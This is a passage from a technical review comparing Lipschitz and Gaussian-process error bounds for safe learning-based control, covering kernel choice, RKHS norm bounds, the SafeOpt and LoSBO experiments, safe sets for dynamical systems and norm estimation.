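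Lederer and colleagues prefer the Bayesian assumption in one respect: it covers far more functions, which for this kernel means all continuous ones. This is true only in the sense that draws from the prior can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function. The draws are infinitely smooth, so the prior gives |x| a probability of zero.

The learner can choose a rougher kernel, such as one from the *Matérn* family, whose parameter ν sets the smoothness. At ν = 1/2 the kernel is exp(−r/ℓ), and as ν grows it approaches the squared-exponential kernel. On a bounded interval, the RKHS for ν = 1/2 contains |x|, but it also contains |x|^(3/4), which is infinitely steep at 0, so no bound on the norm implies a Lipschitz constant. For ν = 3/2, a norm bound B implies the Lipschitz constant √3·B/ℓ, but the RKHS excludes |x|. In one dimension, no Matérn kernel both allows |x| and gives a Lipschitz guarantee,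 because the first requires ν below 1 and the second requires ν above 1.

A Lipschitz kernel does not always make f Lipschitz, although Prajapat and colleagues cite Fiedler for that claim. In general, Fiedler proves only that f then changes by at most a multiple of the square root of the distance, and the stronger claim can fail for the kernel exp(−r/ℓ). Their guarantee is unaffected, because they assume Lipschitz dynamics separately.

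### The running example with a norm bound

The table compares the two assumptions on the exact observations f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 0.9. The GP uses the squared-exponential kernel with ℓ = 1 and B = 2.

| | x = 0.5 | x = 2 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP interval, B = 2 | 0.15 to 0.84 | −0.73 to 2.23 | −2 to 2 |
| Lipschitz envelope, L = 1.2 | 0.3 to 0.6 | −0.3 to 2.1 | −9.9 to 11.7 |
| Lipschitz envelope, L = 2 | −0.1 to 1.0 | −1.1 to 2.9 | −17.1 to 18.9 |
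| True next state | 0.45 | 1.8 | 9 |

At x = 10 the GP interval is by far the narrowest, but it does not contain the true value. Under this kernel, a function with norm at most B never exceeds B in magnitude, so B = 2 rules out every next state above 2, whatever the current state. The true function 0.9x passes 2 at about x = 2.2 and leaves the GP interval at about x = 2.5.

One cannot detect this from the two observations. Dette and Zhigljavsky explain that, when the data are exact, the posterior mean has the smallest norm of all functions in the RKHS that fit them. In the example this norm is √(yᵀK⁻¹y) = 1.13, so the data rule out B = 1 but not B = 2. The norm is a lower bound on B, just as the steepest observed slope is a lower bound on L. A third observation at x = 2 would raise it to 1.82, still below 2. Only an observation further out, such as f(3) = 2.7, would rule out B = 2.

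A larger B would not make the assumption true. Dette and Zhigljavsky credit Minh (2010) with proving that the squared-exponential RKHS contains no polynomial except zero. Functions in this space are analytic, so one that equalled 0.9x on some interval would equal it on the whole line. That is impossible because functions in the space are also bounded. Restricting the states to between 0 and 1 therefore doesn't help. The GP is *misspecified*, meaning that the true system does not satisfy its assumptions, even though its intervals at 0.5 and 2 contain the true values.

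An engineer who expects a linear trend can add the product x·x′ to the kernel so that the space includes linear functions. Subtracting a nominal model is less reliable here because the residual can also be a polynomial. For example, subtracting g(x) = 0.8x leaves 0.1x.

The first two rows of the table do not show which method is tighter, because B = 2 implies L = 2, not L = 1.2. Every GP interval in the table lies well inside the envelope for L = 2. A norm bound of B = 1.2 would imply L = 1.2, and it is also consistent with the two observations. The GP interval at x = 2 would then run from −0.14 to 1.63 and exclude the true value of 1.8. The norm bound is a stronger assumption than the Lipschitz bound it implies, which explains both the narrower intervals and the failures.

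### Far from the data, and as data accumulate

At x = 10 the squared-exponential GP at least returned to its prior uncertainty. With more observations it may not. Karvonen and Oates prove that for n exact observations anywhere in an interval of length w, the posterior variance throughout that interval is at most

2·(√2·w/ℓ)²ⁿ/n!.

For w = ℓ = 1 and 20 observations, the standard deviation is below one millionth everywhere between 0 and 1, even if all 20 observations lie between 0 and 0.1. In that case, the Lipschitz envelope for L = 1.2 would still allow an error of up to about 1.1 at x = 1, depending on the outputs.

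The tiny variance is correct for analytic functions, since their values near one point determine the rest. Karvonen and Oates argue that engineers rarely have grounds to assume a function is analytic, and that without them overconfidence is almost inevitable. Fitting the length scale to the data doesn't solve the problem, because a shorter length scale makes the variance fall more slowly both near the data and far from them.

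Matérn kernels avoid this problem. Karvonen and Oates show that within a distance of 1 from the data, the posterior standard deviation is at least a constant times the distance to the nearest observation raised to the power ν. With ν = 1, this lower limit is proportional to the distance, like the worst-case error under a Lipschitz bound. Karvonen and Oates recommend ν = 3/2 or 5/2 as a default. For a learner that has to act outside the observed region, the choice of kernel can matter more than the choice of β.

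Inside a well-sampled region, assuming more smoothness gives a tighter error bound. With twenty evenly spaced observations between 0 and 1, the error is at most 0.03 under the Lipschitz bound with L = 1.2, and at most about 0.000002 under the squared-exponential kernel with B = 2. A Matérn kernel falls between the two. For a function of one input, its standard deviation shrinks in proportion to n^(−ν), where n is the number of observations, while the Lipschitz bound shrinks as 1/n.

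With noisy data, the comparison depends on the shape of the noise. Huang and colleagues describe bounded noise by an exponent η, where the probability of an error within ε of the maximum is at least proportional to ε^η. Uniform noise has η = 1. If a learner with n observations and d inputs uses only the observations within a distance h of a state, it has about n·hᵈ of them, and their most extreme error falls short of the maximum by about (n·hᵈ)^(−1/η). The Lipschitz midpoint relies on these extreme errors, so its error is roughly h plus that shortfall. Choosing h to balance the two terms gives an error of about n^(−1/(d+η)), ignoring logarithmic factors. A method that averages the noise replaces the shortfall with (n·hᵈ)^(−1/2) and reaches n^(−1/(d+2)).

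The Lipschitz midpoint thus converges faster than averaging when η is below 2, and slower when η is above 2. With one input and uniform noise, halving the midpoint's error takes about four times as much data, compared with eight times for averaging. This comparison assumes only that f is Lipschitz. If f is smoother, a GP with a suitable kernel can exploit the extra smoothness, but the midpoint cannot.

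These rates apply to predictions, but a GP guarantee also requires σ to shrink faster than β grows. Lederer and colleagues show that their bound converges to zero if σ falls slightly faster than 1/√(ln n), a much weaker requirement than earlier norm-based bounds imposed for the squared-exponential kernel.

### Which number an engineer can supply

L has a direct physical meaning, such as degrees per volt, so an engineer can check its value against experience. B has no such meaning apart from the kernel. The table gives the smallest norm of any function that fits the two observations in the running example.

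| Length scale ℓ | Smallest B that fits the data |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 1.91 |
| 3 | 2.78 |

The assumption B = 2 is easily consistent with the data for ℓ = 1, barely consistent for ℓ = 2, and inconsistent for ℓ = 3.

B is also far more sensitive than L to fine detail. Doubling a ripple's frequency doubles its slope, and so its contribution to L. The squared-exponential norm multiplies a component of frequency ω by exp(ℓ²ω²/4). For ℓ = 1, going from ω = 3 to ω = 6 increases this factor about 850 times. An engineer who can roughly estimate a response's steepness will seldom know its frequency content that precisely.

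Fiedler and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot currently derive a bound on the RKHS norm from their usual prior knowledge. *Event-triggered Control and Online Learning for Networked Systems under Computational Delays* (2026) still describes finding tighter certified bounds as an open problem. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) infers the norm from how fast the approximation error shrinks as samples accumulate. This method requires exact samples and safe access to the function, which is realistic when a computer program defines the function but not when the learner is experimenting on an unfamiliar machine.

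Data alone cannot confirm L either, but a physical law can sometimes supply it. The Bayesian reading of a GP needs neither number, but it does need a prior that describes the system. Practitioners also usually fit the kernel's parameters to the same data, and the stated probability then leaves out the uncertainty about those parameters.

### Noise and computing time

A Lipschitz envelope requires every error to be at most e in size but assumes nothing else about the errors' distribution. It remains valid if a sensor always reads 0.03 too high, provided e is at least 0.03. The GP multiplier above requires errors that average zero given everything measured so far, so a constant bias violates its assumption, and repeating the measurement doesn't remove the bias. The multiplier does cover Gaussian noise, for which no finite e exists. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian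 Noise* (2026) develops bounds for other kinds of noise. The deterministic bound of Lahr and colleagues makes the same kind of noise assumption as the envelope, so a learner can use B instead of L without changing how it treats noise.

GP regression takes more computation than a Lipschitz bound. The standard method factorises an n × n matrix, which takes time proportional to n³. Each new standard deviation then takes time proportional to n², compared with n for a Lipschitz query. For the 43,000 points recorded in the aircraft simulation by Choi and colleagues, the matrix would have about 1.8 billion entries.

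*Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) reduces the computation by replacing the kernel with a finite set of trigonometric functions. The approximation adds a term to the error bound, which still requires B.

Rounding errors also cause difficulty when the data are exact. For the squared-exponential kernel with ℓ = 2 and evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, Karvonen and Oates find that eight points are enough to make the kernel matrix too ill-conditioned for standard double precision. Software usually avoids this by adding a small artificial noise variance to the matrix, which changes the model. Matérn kernels with small ν are much more stable.

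### Using both assumptions

Some methods combine a GP with a Lipschitz constant. An influential early example is *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017), which splits the dynamics into a known model and an unknown error and assumes that both are Lipschitz. It also assumes a statistical model, such as a GP, whose intervals μ ± βσ contain the true next state everywhere with probability at least 1 − δ.

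They aim to find a *region of attraction*, a set of states from which a controller brings the system to its goal without leaving the set. They use a *Lyapunov function* v, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, like the energy of a pendulum measured from its resting position. If v decreases at every step from every state with v(x) ≤ c, except the goal, those states form a region of attraction.

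The GP supplies an upper limit on v at the next state,

upper limit = v(μ) + L_v·β·σ,

where L_v is the Lipschitz constant of v. To cover every state with finitely many checks, Berkenkamp and colleagues add a Lipschitz margin, as in the earlier recipe for barrier certificates. On a grid with every state within τ of a grid point, they require

upper limit < v(x) − (L_v·L_f·(L_π + 1) + L_v)·τ

at each grid point. Here L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the controller. The margin covers the most that v(x) and v at the next state can change over a distance τ, including the effect of the changed action.

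In the running example, with v(x) = |x|, L_v = 1, L_f = 1.2 and no action, the margin is 2.2τ. The true system reduces |x| by 10 percent per step, which is 0.05 at x = 0.5, so even a perfect model would pass the test there only if τ were below 0.023. The decrease approaches zero near the goal, so no grid is fine enough there. The method therefore starts from a small region around the goal where an existing controller is already known to work.

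Unlike the imaginary grid of Lederer and colleagues, this grid requires computation at every point, so overestimating L_f adds a lot of computing time, especially with many state variables. But the grid points don't require measurements, because the GP predicts the dynamics between observations. The Lipschitz constant is used only to extend the computed results to states between grid points.

The algorithm then alternates between improving the controller and measuring where the model is uncertain, using only state–action pairs that keep the system inside the certified region. In simulation, it improved a neural-network controller for an inverted pendulum without letting the pendulum fall. Prajapat and colleagues, whose method learns along a single trajectory without resets, still assume Lipschitz dynamics and a known norm bound for each state variable.

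If the learner computes L_f as B/ℓ, a wrong B invalidates both parts of the argument. A value of L_f from physics doesn't depend on the kernel, and it lets the learner compare the two intervals for the next state. Their overlap is no wider than either interval, but it is valid only if both assumptions hold. At x = 10 in the running example, with B = 2 and L = 1.2, the overlap is the GP's interval, −2 to 2, which excludes the true value of 9. A learner unsure which assumption to trust has to plan for every next state in either interval, so it loses the narrower bound that was the reason for using a GP.

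## Lipschitz and Gaussian-process guarantees compared in experiments

Two studies each tested a Lipschitz guarantee and a GP guarantee on the same problems. The Lipschitz guarantee did better in the study that tuned a single performance measure, while the GP guarantee did better in the one that computed safe sets for moving systems.

### Tuning without an unsafe trial

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* compares its algorithm LoSBO with SafeOpt, a popular algorithm from 2015. Both look for the best setting without trying any that scores below the safety threshold. For each trial, they consider the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe region, and pick the one where the GP is most uncertain.

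To decide whether a setting is safe, SafeOpt and LoSBO both take a lower limit on performance at another setting and subtract L times the distance between the two. SafeOpt's lower limit is the GP's μ − βσ, so its safety guarantee needs both a valid Lipschitz constant and a valid GP bound. LoSBO instead uses the measured value minus a noise allowance E, so a poor GP can make it search badly but cannot make it unsafe.

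The researchers generated 100 functions of one input from the RKHS of the squared-exponential kernel, each with a norm of exactly 10. They set each threshold slightly below the function's average value, so that some inputs were safe and others were not. Each algorithm ran 10,000 times on every function, with 20 trials per run and measurement errors of up to 0.01. SafeOpt used either the common shortcut β = 2 or a valid formula for β with one of three norm bounds B. The formula allowed a failure probability of 1 percent.

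| Algorithm | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

Final performance is 0 at the threshold and 100 percent at the function's highest value anywhere.

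With B set to the correct norm, SafeOpt had no violations in a million runs, but 30 percent of the runs never started. With B = 2.5, nearly all runs started, but on the worst function more than one in eight tried an unsafe setting. An engineer who doesn't know the norm can set B too high or too low, and can't find a good value by trial and error because an unsafe trial is already a failure.

In a separate test, β = 2 often failed away from the data. The researchers drew 100 inputs between 0 and 1 and checked whether the interval μ ± 2σ contained the function at every input from −2 to 2. It failed for 27 percent of the datasets on average, with large differences between functions. Far from the data, the interval covers only values from −2 to 2, whereas a function with norm 10 can reach 10. Unsafe trials were rarer than failed intervals because an interval can fail without the algorithm choosing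 an unsafe setting.

SafeOpt can also fail when the norm is correct but the kernel is wrong. In a test on functions from a Matérn kernel, the researchers gave the GP a length scale four times too long. They report violations in 12.57 percent of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs on the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, since the average rate cannot exceed the worst function's rate, but even 943 is more than nine times what the guarantee permits. LoSBO's guarantee doesn't depend on the length scale. A length scale five times too short worsened the performance of both algorithms, while using a squared-exponential kernel for Matérn functions barely affected performance.

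### How general LoSBO's advantage is

LoSBO beat SafeOpt even when SafeOpt had the correct kernel and norm. The researchers attribute this to LoSBO's use of an optimistic β = 2 for searching, which would be unsafe in SafeOpt.

The published settings suggest another reason. After measuring the starting point once, LoSBO subtracts E = 0.02 from the reading, while SafeOpt with B = 10 subtracts about 1, because the posterior standard deviation there is about 0.1 and β is about 10.4. SafeOpt therefore cannot certify any new points if the starting point is less than about 1 above the threshold.

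Much of that margin comes from the GP's noise variance, which the researchers set to 0.01. That corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.1, although no error exceeded 0.01. With a variance of 0.0001, SafeOpt would have subtracted about 0.14. The form of the bound matters too, because β multiplies a single σ that combines the effects of noise and missing data. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* separates the two and applies B only to the part that would remain without noise. With this bound, the margin would fall from about 1 to about 0.11, even if the variance stayed at 0.01. SafeOpt could then start far more often, though its margin would still be several times LoSBO's.

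The noise allowance, E, was twice the largest error, which is more than LoSBO needs for safety. The extra allowance keeps later readings from falling below the threshold, so noise can't trigger an emergency stop at a safe setting.

The Lipschitz constant, however, was nearly exact. The researchers computed the slope of the true function on a fine grid and multiplied the largest slope by 1.1. In the earlier exploration example, a constant 1.1 times too large would let each trial cover 91 percent of the remaining distance to the limit, compared with 10 percent for L = 5. SafeOpt received the same constant, so this did not favour LoSBO directly, but both algorithms would explore more slowly with a constant that an engineer could justify. The researchers also tested a norm bound four times too small, but not a Lipschitz constant four times too small, which could have made LoSBO unsafe.

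LoSBO is not guaranteed to explore well, and the researchers suspect that it gets stuck on some functions, though they encountered no such functions in their experiments.

The task was also much simpler than predicting dynamics, because the algorithms measured a single safety value directly. Each trial started from scratch, so errors could not build up over several steps.

### Controllers and a real car

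Fiedler and colleagues argue that these results matter for control because engineers often tune a controller while it runs the real machine. They conclude that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on a norm bound. They propose keeping the safety rule separate from the search, so that engineers can adjust the GP freely.

A Lipschitz constant can be hard to supply here too. One performance measure they mention is a controller's total cost over unlimited time. For a system x' = ax that starts at 1, where the controller's setting determines a and the cost is the sum of the squared states, the total is 1/(1 − a²). The slope of this cost with respect to a is about 50 at a = 0.9 and about 5,000 at a = 0.99, and it grows without limit as a approaches 1, so no finite L covers every stable setting. If the engineer counts only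 the first 20 states, the slope at a = 1 is 380, so a finite constant exists but is large.

The same difficulty affects norm bounds. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) compare a = 0.9999, which is stable, with a = 1.0001, which is not. They expect the largest norms in unsafe regions, so they bound the norm separately in small cubes around the settings already tried.

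*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) extends LoSBO to several safety constraints and uses it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving car. Each lap of a test track was one trial. Every constraint had its own Lipschitz constant and noise bound, and a new setting had to satisfy all the constraints, although different laps could certify different ones. In simulation, the algorithm performed about as well as the multi-constraint version of SafeOpt. On a real test vehicle, it improved the controller, and the car did not leave the track or violate any other constraint. The vehicle test shows that the method is practical, but it is weak evidence that the constants were valid, because a constant that is too small does not always lead to a violation.

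SafeOpt and LoSBO both search a grid of settings, which becomes impractical with more than about three inputs. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* therefore includes a variant that searches directly inside the certified balls. With one input, this variant performed slightly worse than LoSBO and better than SafeOpt. With two, six and ten inputs, the paper compares it only with random search.

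### Safe sets for moving systems

Oh and colleagues compared the Lipschitz and Gaussian-process (GP) assumptions on the dynamics. Their method takes the data-driven Hamiltonian of Choi and colleagues and replaces the Lipschitz limit on each velocity with an ellipsoid around the GP's prediction. Both methods used the same noise-free data, and the Lipschitz method used a constant computed from the true dynamics.

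The first test system had two state variables and one action. Its true dynamics were a random draw from the GP prior that the method assumed. The system had to keep its first state variable between −1 and 1 for one second, and the methods had 100 observations.

The Lipschitz method, with L = 2.42, recovered 51.3 percent of the true safe set. The GP method's share depended on the permitted failure probability Δ and on whether β was analytic or sampled. The analytic β covers all states and actions, while the sampled β covers only the grid points used in the computation.

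| Δ | GP with analytic β | GP with sampled β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.8% | 78.8% |
| 0.1 | 63.0% | 74.6% |
| 0.01 | 54.5% | 70.9% |
| 0.001 | 48.7% | 68.3% |

The GP method recovered more than the Lipschitz method in every case except with the analytic β and Δ = 0.001, where it recovered slightly less. None of the computed sets contained an unsafe state.

This last result is weak evidence about whether the probabilities are right. With the sampled β for Δ = 0.5, the true dynamics lay outside the GP's ellipsoid at some grid point, 4.41 standard deviations from the prediction when the limit was 4.26. The safe set was still correct, because an error matters only where it makes the system look safer than it is. The researchers also tested the sampled β on 10,000 new functions, and the failure rate matched Δ closely. But they drew those functions from the GP's own posterior, so the test confirms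 the calculation but cannot reveal a wrong prior.

All the percentages for this system come from one function. Oh and colleagues drew three functions and chose the one whose safe sets were easiest to see in a figure, so another draw might give a different gap.

The second test used a system with two state variables and two actions, taken from the Lipschitz method's own benchmark. Each velocity was linear in the state and quadratic in the actions. The system had to reach a small disc around the origin within half a second without leaving a square. The methods had 50 observations, and the GP used the sampled β for Δ = 0.1.

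| Method | Share of the true safe set recovered |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz, L = 6.63 | 11.4% |
| GP, Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 | 57.0% |
| GP, squared-exponential plus linear kernel | 91.9% |
| GP, squared-exponential kernel | 92.4% |

The GP was misspecified because these priors give polynomials like this one zero probability, so the stated 90 percent isn't the probability that this system is safe. The ellipsoids still contained the true velocity at every point checked. With the squared-exponential kernel, the largest error was 3.28 standard deviations, well below the β of 4.11. With the Matérn kernel, the largest error was 4.30 standard deviations and β was 4.44, so a β about 3 percent smaller would have left the true velocity outside an ellipsoid.

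The check covered 10,000 of the 100 million state–action pairs the solver used. The theorem behind the sampled β requires checking all of them, so the guarantee would have been incomplete even with a correct prior.

### Why the Lipschitz method recovered so little

A Lipschitz constant computed from the true dynamics is valid but may not be informative. In the first system, L = 2.42 was the steepest slope on the grid, and the Lipschitz method had to use it everywhere, even though a typical partial derivative was about 0.5.

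In the second system, the observations were also far apart. With 50 random observations in the square, the nearest one to a given state is typically about 0.14 away, so the method subtracts about 0.9 from the speed it can guarantee in any direction. The nearest observation with a useful action is usually further away, so the method subtracts more when it relies on that observation.

The two approaches also differ on untried actions. Under a Lipschitz assumption, an untried action can never have a better guarantee than the recorded action it resembles, because moving away from an observation only loosens the bound. If stronger actions have had stronger effects in the data, a GP can extrapolate that trend. This helps when the dynamics are smooth polynomials, but the prediction would be wrong for a motor already at its maximum torque.

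The comparison also used the simplest form of the Lipschitz method, with a single constant instead of the separate ones that Choi and colleagues allow. In the polynomial test, Oh and colleagues took this constant from a matrix norm that can be up to √2 times the spectral norm. Tighter constants would narrow the gap between 11 and 92 percent, but probably not close it.

### Why the two studies disagree

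LoSBO measures the safety value directly and moves outwards in short steps, so it stays close to its data, where a Lipschitz bound is fairly tight. SafeOpt's bound is much looser there, because it multiplies the uncertainty that noise leaves at a measured setting by a β of more than 10. The study by Oh and colleagues had no noise, and each method had to bound velocities across a whole region from 50 or 100 observations. The Lipschitz margin grows in proportion to distance from the data, while a GP with a smooth kernel can combine several observations to predict what lies between them.

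The GP methods also used very different multipliers. SafeOpt needed a β that was valid for every function with norm 10. Oh and colleagues needed a β that was valid for most functions drawn from the posterior, and values between about 4 and 8 were sufficient. They could not have used SafeOpt's formula on their first system, because a function drawn from a GP almost surely has no finite norm.

The guarantees are therefore not equivalent. LoSBO is safe in every run if L and E are valid. For any function that satisfies its norm bound, SafeOpt is safe with 99 percent probability over the measurement errors. Oh and colleagues' safe sets are correct for a chosen share of systems drawn from the posterior. The 78.8 percent result relies on a guarantee that may fail half the time, whereas the guarantee behind the 51.3 percent result cannot fail if L is valid. The comparison at Δ = 0.001 is fairer,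 and there the GP's advantage depends on which β the engineer accepts.

Both studies also gave each method information that nobody has about an unfamiliar machine. The exception for GPs is the polynomial test, where the kernel was fitted to the data. This test is good evidence that a GP can work well on smooth dynamics without exact prior knowledge. In the wrong-length-scale test, however, a GP that assumed too much smoothness made SafeOpt unsafe.

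### Estimating the norm from data

Reliable estimates of the RKHS norm would remove SafeOpt's main weakness. The norm of the GP's mean is a lower bound on the true norm and rises as data accumulate. *PACSBO* (2024) trains a neural network to estimate where it will level off, given its current value and a measure of how densely the algorithm has sampled. The training examples are random functions with known norms.

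Tokmak and colleagues added a statistical argument. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data to within the noise and computes their norms. It discards some of the largest norms, up to nearly 80 with their settings, and uses the largest remaining one as B. They prove that, with 99 percent confidence, B is large enough with probability at least 90 percent. Including the chance that noise breaks the GP bound, the tuning process is safe with a probability of about 89 percent.

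The estimate was too low for two of 200 test functions. On a function with norm 5, SafeOpt did not find the best setting in the available trials when its assumed norm bound B was 25, and it tried unsafe settings when B was 1. The new algorithm found the best setting safely. It also tuned two gains of a real inverted pendulum in 30 trials, none of which were unsafe.

The proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this puts a prior on the function and makes the method essentially Bayesian. The guarantee therefore no longer covers every function with a given norm. They also criticize LoSBO, arguing that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating a norm. This criticism is fair when both must be estimated from data, but an engineer can sometimes get the Lipschitz constant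 from physics.

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* avoids random functions. It fits the kernel model to denser and denser grids of exact samples and records the squared norm each time. If the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, theory predicts that the remaining gap shrinks like a power of the covering radius h. One algorithm fits the curve

squared norm of the model = c − c′·hᵇ

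and takes √c as the estimate. Another fits the increase from each grid to the next and adds up all the increases still to come, which should give an upper bound.

Both algorithms estimated the norm to within about 1 percent wherever the researchers knew its true value. For sin(2πx), the true norm was 4.5, 21.2 or 64.7, depending on which of three Matérn kernels they used, so a norm is hard to interpret without knowing its kernel. The researchers write that the second algorithm never underestimated the norm, but their table lists an estimate of 4.49873 for a true value of 4.49880. The error is negligible in practice, but it shows that the "upper bound" is still an estimate.

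They then applied the first algorithm to a controller for a chemical reactor. The controller solves an optimisation problem at every step, and engineers want to replace it with a formula that is faster to evaluate. The unknown function is a computer program, so sampling it is safe and exact. The estimated norm was 46. With 50 samples, the resulting error bound held at all 10,000 points of a test grid.

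As with a Lipschitz constant, certainty requires an assumption about how the function varies between samples. Here that assumption is the extra smoothness, but the theory describes only what happens as the grid becomes infinitely fine. The method also used up to 513 samples for functions of one input and 6,561 for functions of two, so it is not yet practical for many inputs.

### GP methods that control dynamics

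Recent GP methods for controlling unknown dynamics still need such constants. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) starts with no data and no backup controller. It assumes a known function that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. At each moment, the controller looks for an action that keeps this function from falling too fast even in the GP's worst case. If there is none, it tries the action with the best optimistic prediction, measures the result and updates the GP.

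They prove that, with high probability, a certified action becomes available before the system reaches the boundary. This requires the controller to take measurements often enough, but the printed theorem reverses the inequality and so requires a long interval between measurements. The proof also needs a norm bound for every component of the dynamics and a limit on the system's speed. In simulations of cruise control and a quadcopter, the method kept both systems safe.

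*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) uses both assumptions to predict several steps ahead. It draws many functions from the GP and uses each one for every step of a predicted path, which avoids the overestimate caused by letting the dynamics change between steps. Drawing more functions reduces the remaining model error, and a Lipschitz constant limits how far this error and the process noise can push the system from the sampled paths. The constant still compounds over the steps, but it multiplies a small remaining error instead of the distance to the nearest observation.
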